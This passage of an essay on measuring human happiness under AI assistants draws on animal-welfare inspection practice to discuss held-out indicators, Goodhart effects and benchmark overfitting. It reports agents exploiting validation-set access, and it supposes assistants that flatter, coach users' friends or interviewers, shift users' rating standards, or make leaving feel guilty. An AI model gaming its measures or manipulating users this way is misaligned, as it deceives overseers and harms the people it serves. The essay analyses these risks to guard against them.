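*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a comparable stress test on AI agents that do machine-learning research. The researchers gave agents access to individual examples from a validation set, the data normally used to check a model during development, and told them to maximize their score on it aggressively. The agents found strategies that worked only with access to that set. The instructions were deliberately extreme, so the test shows what agents can find when they search hard more than what they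 do by default.

A search that finds no faults gives only limited reassurance. After 300 random attempts without a fault, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts would find one, but a program that makes a million attempts could still find thousands. The practice still transfers, but testers need a search at least as capable as the program's own, and they need to repeat it after every change to the system, because a new version may be able to do things the old one couldn't.

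### Treat disagreement as a reason to investigate

In 2013 Andreasen and colleagues compared Welfare Quality scores for dairy herds with observers' judgements of the cows' overall mood, based on body language. The two correlated poorly. This gave researchers a reason to look for what each method was missing, though it didn't show which one was wrong.

Measures of individual people disagree too often for anyone to investigate every case. Self-ratings and friends' ratings correlate at .42, so if both follow bell curves, about 36% of people will be above average on one and below average on the other. It makes more sense to look for disagreement between group averages, such as when a new version of an assistant raises evening ratings but friends notice no difference.

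This practice transfers only if disagreements between measures go to someone who can stop the system. If designers instead subtract a penalty from the reward when measures disagree, the program gains by making them agree, and coaching the friends would work as well as improving anyone's life. OpenAI's expert testers gave a similar warning before the GPT-4o update, but the company went with the good scores.

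### Keep the assessor separate from the keeper

In the Portuguese study, a certification company, not the farmer, carried out the official inspection. A happiness program that looks after people and also collects their ratings acts as both farmer and inspector. Its designers can give the assessment to an outside organization, but this won't help much if that organization uses the same ratings the program has learned to raise. The organization needs *held-out indicators*, measures that the designers keep out of training and reward and use only for checking.

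Suppose a company tests three versions of an assistant (policies), each on 400 people for three months. One gives practical help with problems such as broken boilers, one offers constant reassurance, and one only answers questions. The company trains all three on evening mood ratings and approval of the assistant's answers. It holds two other measures out of training, an interview by a researcher who doesn't know which version the person used and a close friend's rating of how the person seems. The table gives invented results as average changes on a scale from 0 to 10.

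| Policy | Evening rating (trained) | Approval (trained) | Interview (held out) | Friend's rating (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical help | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Reassurance | +1.4 | +1.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Answers only | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Reassurance raises the trained indicators by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 for practical help. On the held-out indicators, reassurance has an average gain of zero, while practical help has a gain of 0.5. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, each held-out average has a typical random error of $2/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

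The held-out results give the company a good reason to release the practical version, which it would have rejected on the trained scores alone. Reassurance might still have brought a private relief that neither friends nor interviewers noticed.

### How held-out indicators wear out

The company may still want the high ratings that reassurance gets. Its engineers write 100 variants of that policy, test each on 400 people and keep the one with the best held-out average. Even if none of the variants makes anyone happier, the winner can look good for two reasons.

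The winning variant may have been lucky in who tested it. Chance moves each variant's held-out average by a little under 0.1 points, so the best of 100 will typically show a gain of about 0.2 even if none has a real effect. The company can catch this by testing the winner on new people, where the expected gain is zero if the first result was only luck.

The variants may also differ in how happy they make people *sound*. One might encourage users to tell their friends how well things are going, while another might have them rehearse the best parts of their week and later repeat them to the interviewer. If these effects vary between variants with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 100 will show a gain of about 0.5, as large as the gain from practical help. Testing the variant on new people won't expose this, because it affects them in the same way. The engineers never trained on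 the interview or the friends' ratings, but they turned both into targets by repeatedly using them to select variants.

AI researchers have studied both problems on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) simulated an attacker who could see only the scores from a hidden test panel. The attacker queried a 200-item panel up to 8,000 times, adapting to the results. When the panel was reusable and its exact scores were public, the attacker overfitted it in all 20 runs. The average gap was 3.24, about twice the paper's limit of 1.64. Drawing a fresh subsample each time cut the gap to 1.37, and rounding the scores cut it to zero. With panels of 3,200 items or more, the attacker never exceeded the limit.

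*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) proposes giving the system even less information, only whether each proposed change passed. The test allows for every sequence of passes and failures that could have led to that point. Ten decisions could involve any of 1,023 tests, depending on the earlier results. If the designers want at most a 5% chance of any false pass and divide it equally among these tests, each gets about 0.005%. An improvement must then be about 3.9 standard errors above zero to pass, compared with about 1.6 for a single test. Detecting the same improvement would take five to six times as many people, which is expensive but possible.

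None of this fixes a measure that is wrong in the same way for everyone. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied automated changes to the software around language models and found the same artifact in the search, validation and test questions of one mathematics benchmark. A model could therefore improve on the held-out questions without getting better at mathematics. Interviews have the same weakness if an assistant teaches all its users to give cheerful answers.

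It is still uncertain how quickly held-out indicators become unreliable with reuse. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* notes that people have often reused benchmarks with less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Some of that evidence is from 2019, when human researchers did most of the searching for improvements, so it may not apply to agents that can try thousands of changes.

The practice of separating the assessor from the keeper transfers to AI if the assessor also limits the developer's access to the results. A company might use one set of measures during development and a second only for release decisions, and leave a third unused until it suspects that the second is no longer reliable.

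### Do not alter the subject to pass the test

Welfare schemes can penalize dehorning and tail docking partly because an inspector can see a missing horn or a short tail. An inspector couldn't enforce a similar ban on AI assistants changing people, because assistants do this through conversation, which leaves nothing so easy to see. A complete ban would also rule out much of what makes an assistant useful, since it can't teach or comfort someone without changing them a little.

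Designers can use path-specific objectives to remove an AI's reward for changing selected parts of a person, if they can identify and model those parts. Researchers can also look for shifts in people's standards by asking them to rate the same written description of a stranger's life before and after they use the assistant. If people rate the stranger's life 5 in January and 7 in June, their use of the scale has probably changed, and some of any rise in their ratings of their own lives may have the same cause.

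This check is a held-out indicator, so it will become less reliable if the company selects versions that pass it. It also doesn't distinguish manipulation from welcome help, such as grief counselling.

### Let the subject choose

Marian Dawkins, a long-standing leader in animal welfare science, holds that animals with good welfare are healthy and have what they want, as *Welfare science now* reports. Her view is a good reason to let a hen choose between two pens, even though what an animal wants can differ from what it likes.

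Choice is a much worse measure when the program can create the wants it then satisfies. The woman with an electrode in her thalamus chose to use her device all day. If designers reward a program for the number of users who stay, they also reward it for making people feel guilty about leaving. For people, though, choice can limit what the program may do as well as provide evidence about their happiness. When the widower types "stop asking", the questions should stop, even if more questions would have made him happier. Consent, refusal and leaving should stay out of the score so that the program isn't rewarded for changing them.

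Robertson and colleagues propose a modest version of this, an easily found button that lets social media users reject a type of content. John and colleagues support the idea but point out that companies may not adopt it because it won't make them money. Gabriel and colleagues want relationships with AI assistants to preserve people's autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence.

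*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting users choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" would carry out requests, a "collaborator" would think things through with the user, and a "coach" would challenge them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it.

The right to leave does little for someone who has come to depend on the program. A company could pause the program for two weeks every three months and restart it only for people who choose to resume. The break would let people decide with less influence from the program, though it could hurt someone who relies on it for good reasons. Letting the subject choose still transfers from animal welfare assessment, but as a limit on what the system may do rather than a measure of welfare.

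### Could a few measures be stable?

Even if designers follow all this advice, it isn't clear how long any measure of happiness would stay reliable. Browning and Veit think a few well-chosen proxies can become stable. This would be most plausible if the proxies were what John and colleagues call *index signals*, which can't be inflated because they are causally linked to the goal. A standard example from biology is the height of a tiger's scratch marks on a tree, since a small tiger can't reach high enough to fake them.

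Nobody has found an index signal for happiness. Ratings, smiles and friends' impressions can all change while a person's feelings stay the same. A combination of measures can still be stable in practice if whoever is under pressure to improve them has few ways to do so. A farmer would struggle to improve a herd's hormone levels, gait and choice of pens without meeting many of the cows' needs. An AI assistant that can influence what people tell their friends and interviewers has more options, so Browning and Veit's optimism is more convincing for farms than for AI.

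### Will every new measure fail in turn?

The opposite view is that designers will be stuck on John and colleagues' "proxy treadmill" forever. One of their examples is the hormone that embryos use to signal their quality to the mother. Embryos evolved to produce "heroic" amounts, and mothers evolved to require them. Mutations also made the hormone last longer in the mother's blood.

John and colleagues say that some proxies fail completely, while others inflate and then hold steady, less informative than before but still in use. Their evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that every measure must fail, and the benchmark results also count against it. How quickly measures fail may matter more than whether they all do. If a company needs a year to validate a new measure and its system can make one unreliable in a month, the company will mostly be relying on measures that no longer work.

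*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), a commentary by Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, argues that a diverse and changing pool of agents can reduce proxy failure. John and colleagues suggest changing proxies before agents can game them and dividing the agents into partly isolated teams with different proxies. An AI company could train several assistants on different measures of happiness and test each one on the others' measures. An assistant that improved only on its own measure would be easy to spot, unless the measures shared a fault. John and colleagues suspect that no strategy will be best everywhere.

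### Should anyone maximize happiness at all?

A third position is that measured happiness should inform decisions but nobody should maximize it. Frey and Gallus defend this for governments, and farm inspections often use welfare measurements this way too.

Using a measure to inform a choice differs from maximizing it partly in degree. If several versions of an assistant are equally good and their scores differ only through measurement error, the highest score among three overstates quality by about 0.85 standard deviations of that error, and the highest among a million by about 4.9. A developer who compares a few versions, and has other reasons for choosing between them, selects much less strongly on the measure than a training process does.

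A stricter version would use happiness only as a veto. The company would train an assistant to carry out requests accurately and honestly, then withdraw any version that made people less happy. In the three-policy example, a veto would not have stopped the reassurance policy, because its held-out scores were flat. But the company would have had less reason to build it, since high mood ratings would not have counted in its favor.

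Anderson and colleagues disagree with the third position. They argue that developers already optimize assistants for what people approve of in the moment, and that this objective is incomplete when people want help with their lives. They want companies to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being. It would aim for results such as less regret, better relationships and steady progress towards a person's goals. Psychologists can measure several of these with validated questionnaires. Their idea of well-being is broader than pleasure. For example, a woman in labour may be extremely happy despite great pain. Someone scrolling through social media may enjoy it while knowing that it isn't good for them.

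They are right that refusing to optimize well-being does little good if approval remains the target. But their own proposal has a difficulty, which they partly acknowledge. Long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training tends to favour whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect. A developer who can't wait six months for each questionnaire will probably train a model to predict the answers from the conversation. That prediction then becomes the proxy, and an assistant could learn to produce conversations that only look as though they will help.

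Maximizing long-term well-being is probably better than maximizing approval, but maximizing neither seems safest for a system that can search widely and influence the people it measures. The case for maximizing neither would be weaker for a narrow tool with few possible actions, such as an app that chooses between five sleep exercises.

Competition may make restraint hard to sustain. John and colleagues describe how Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation on its own. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy. A company whose assistant declines to flatter people could face the same problem if people choose assistants by how they feel at the end of a conversation.
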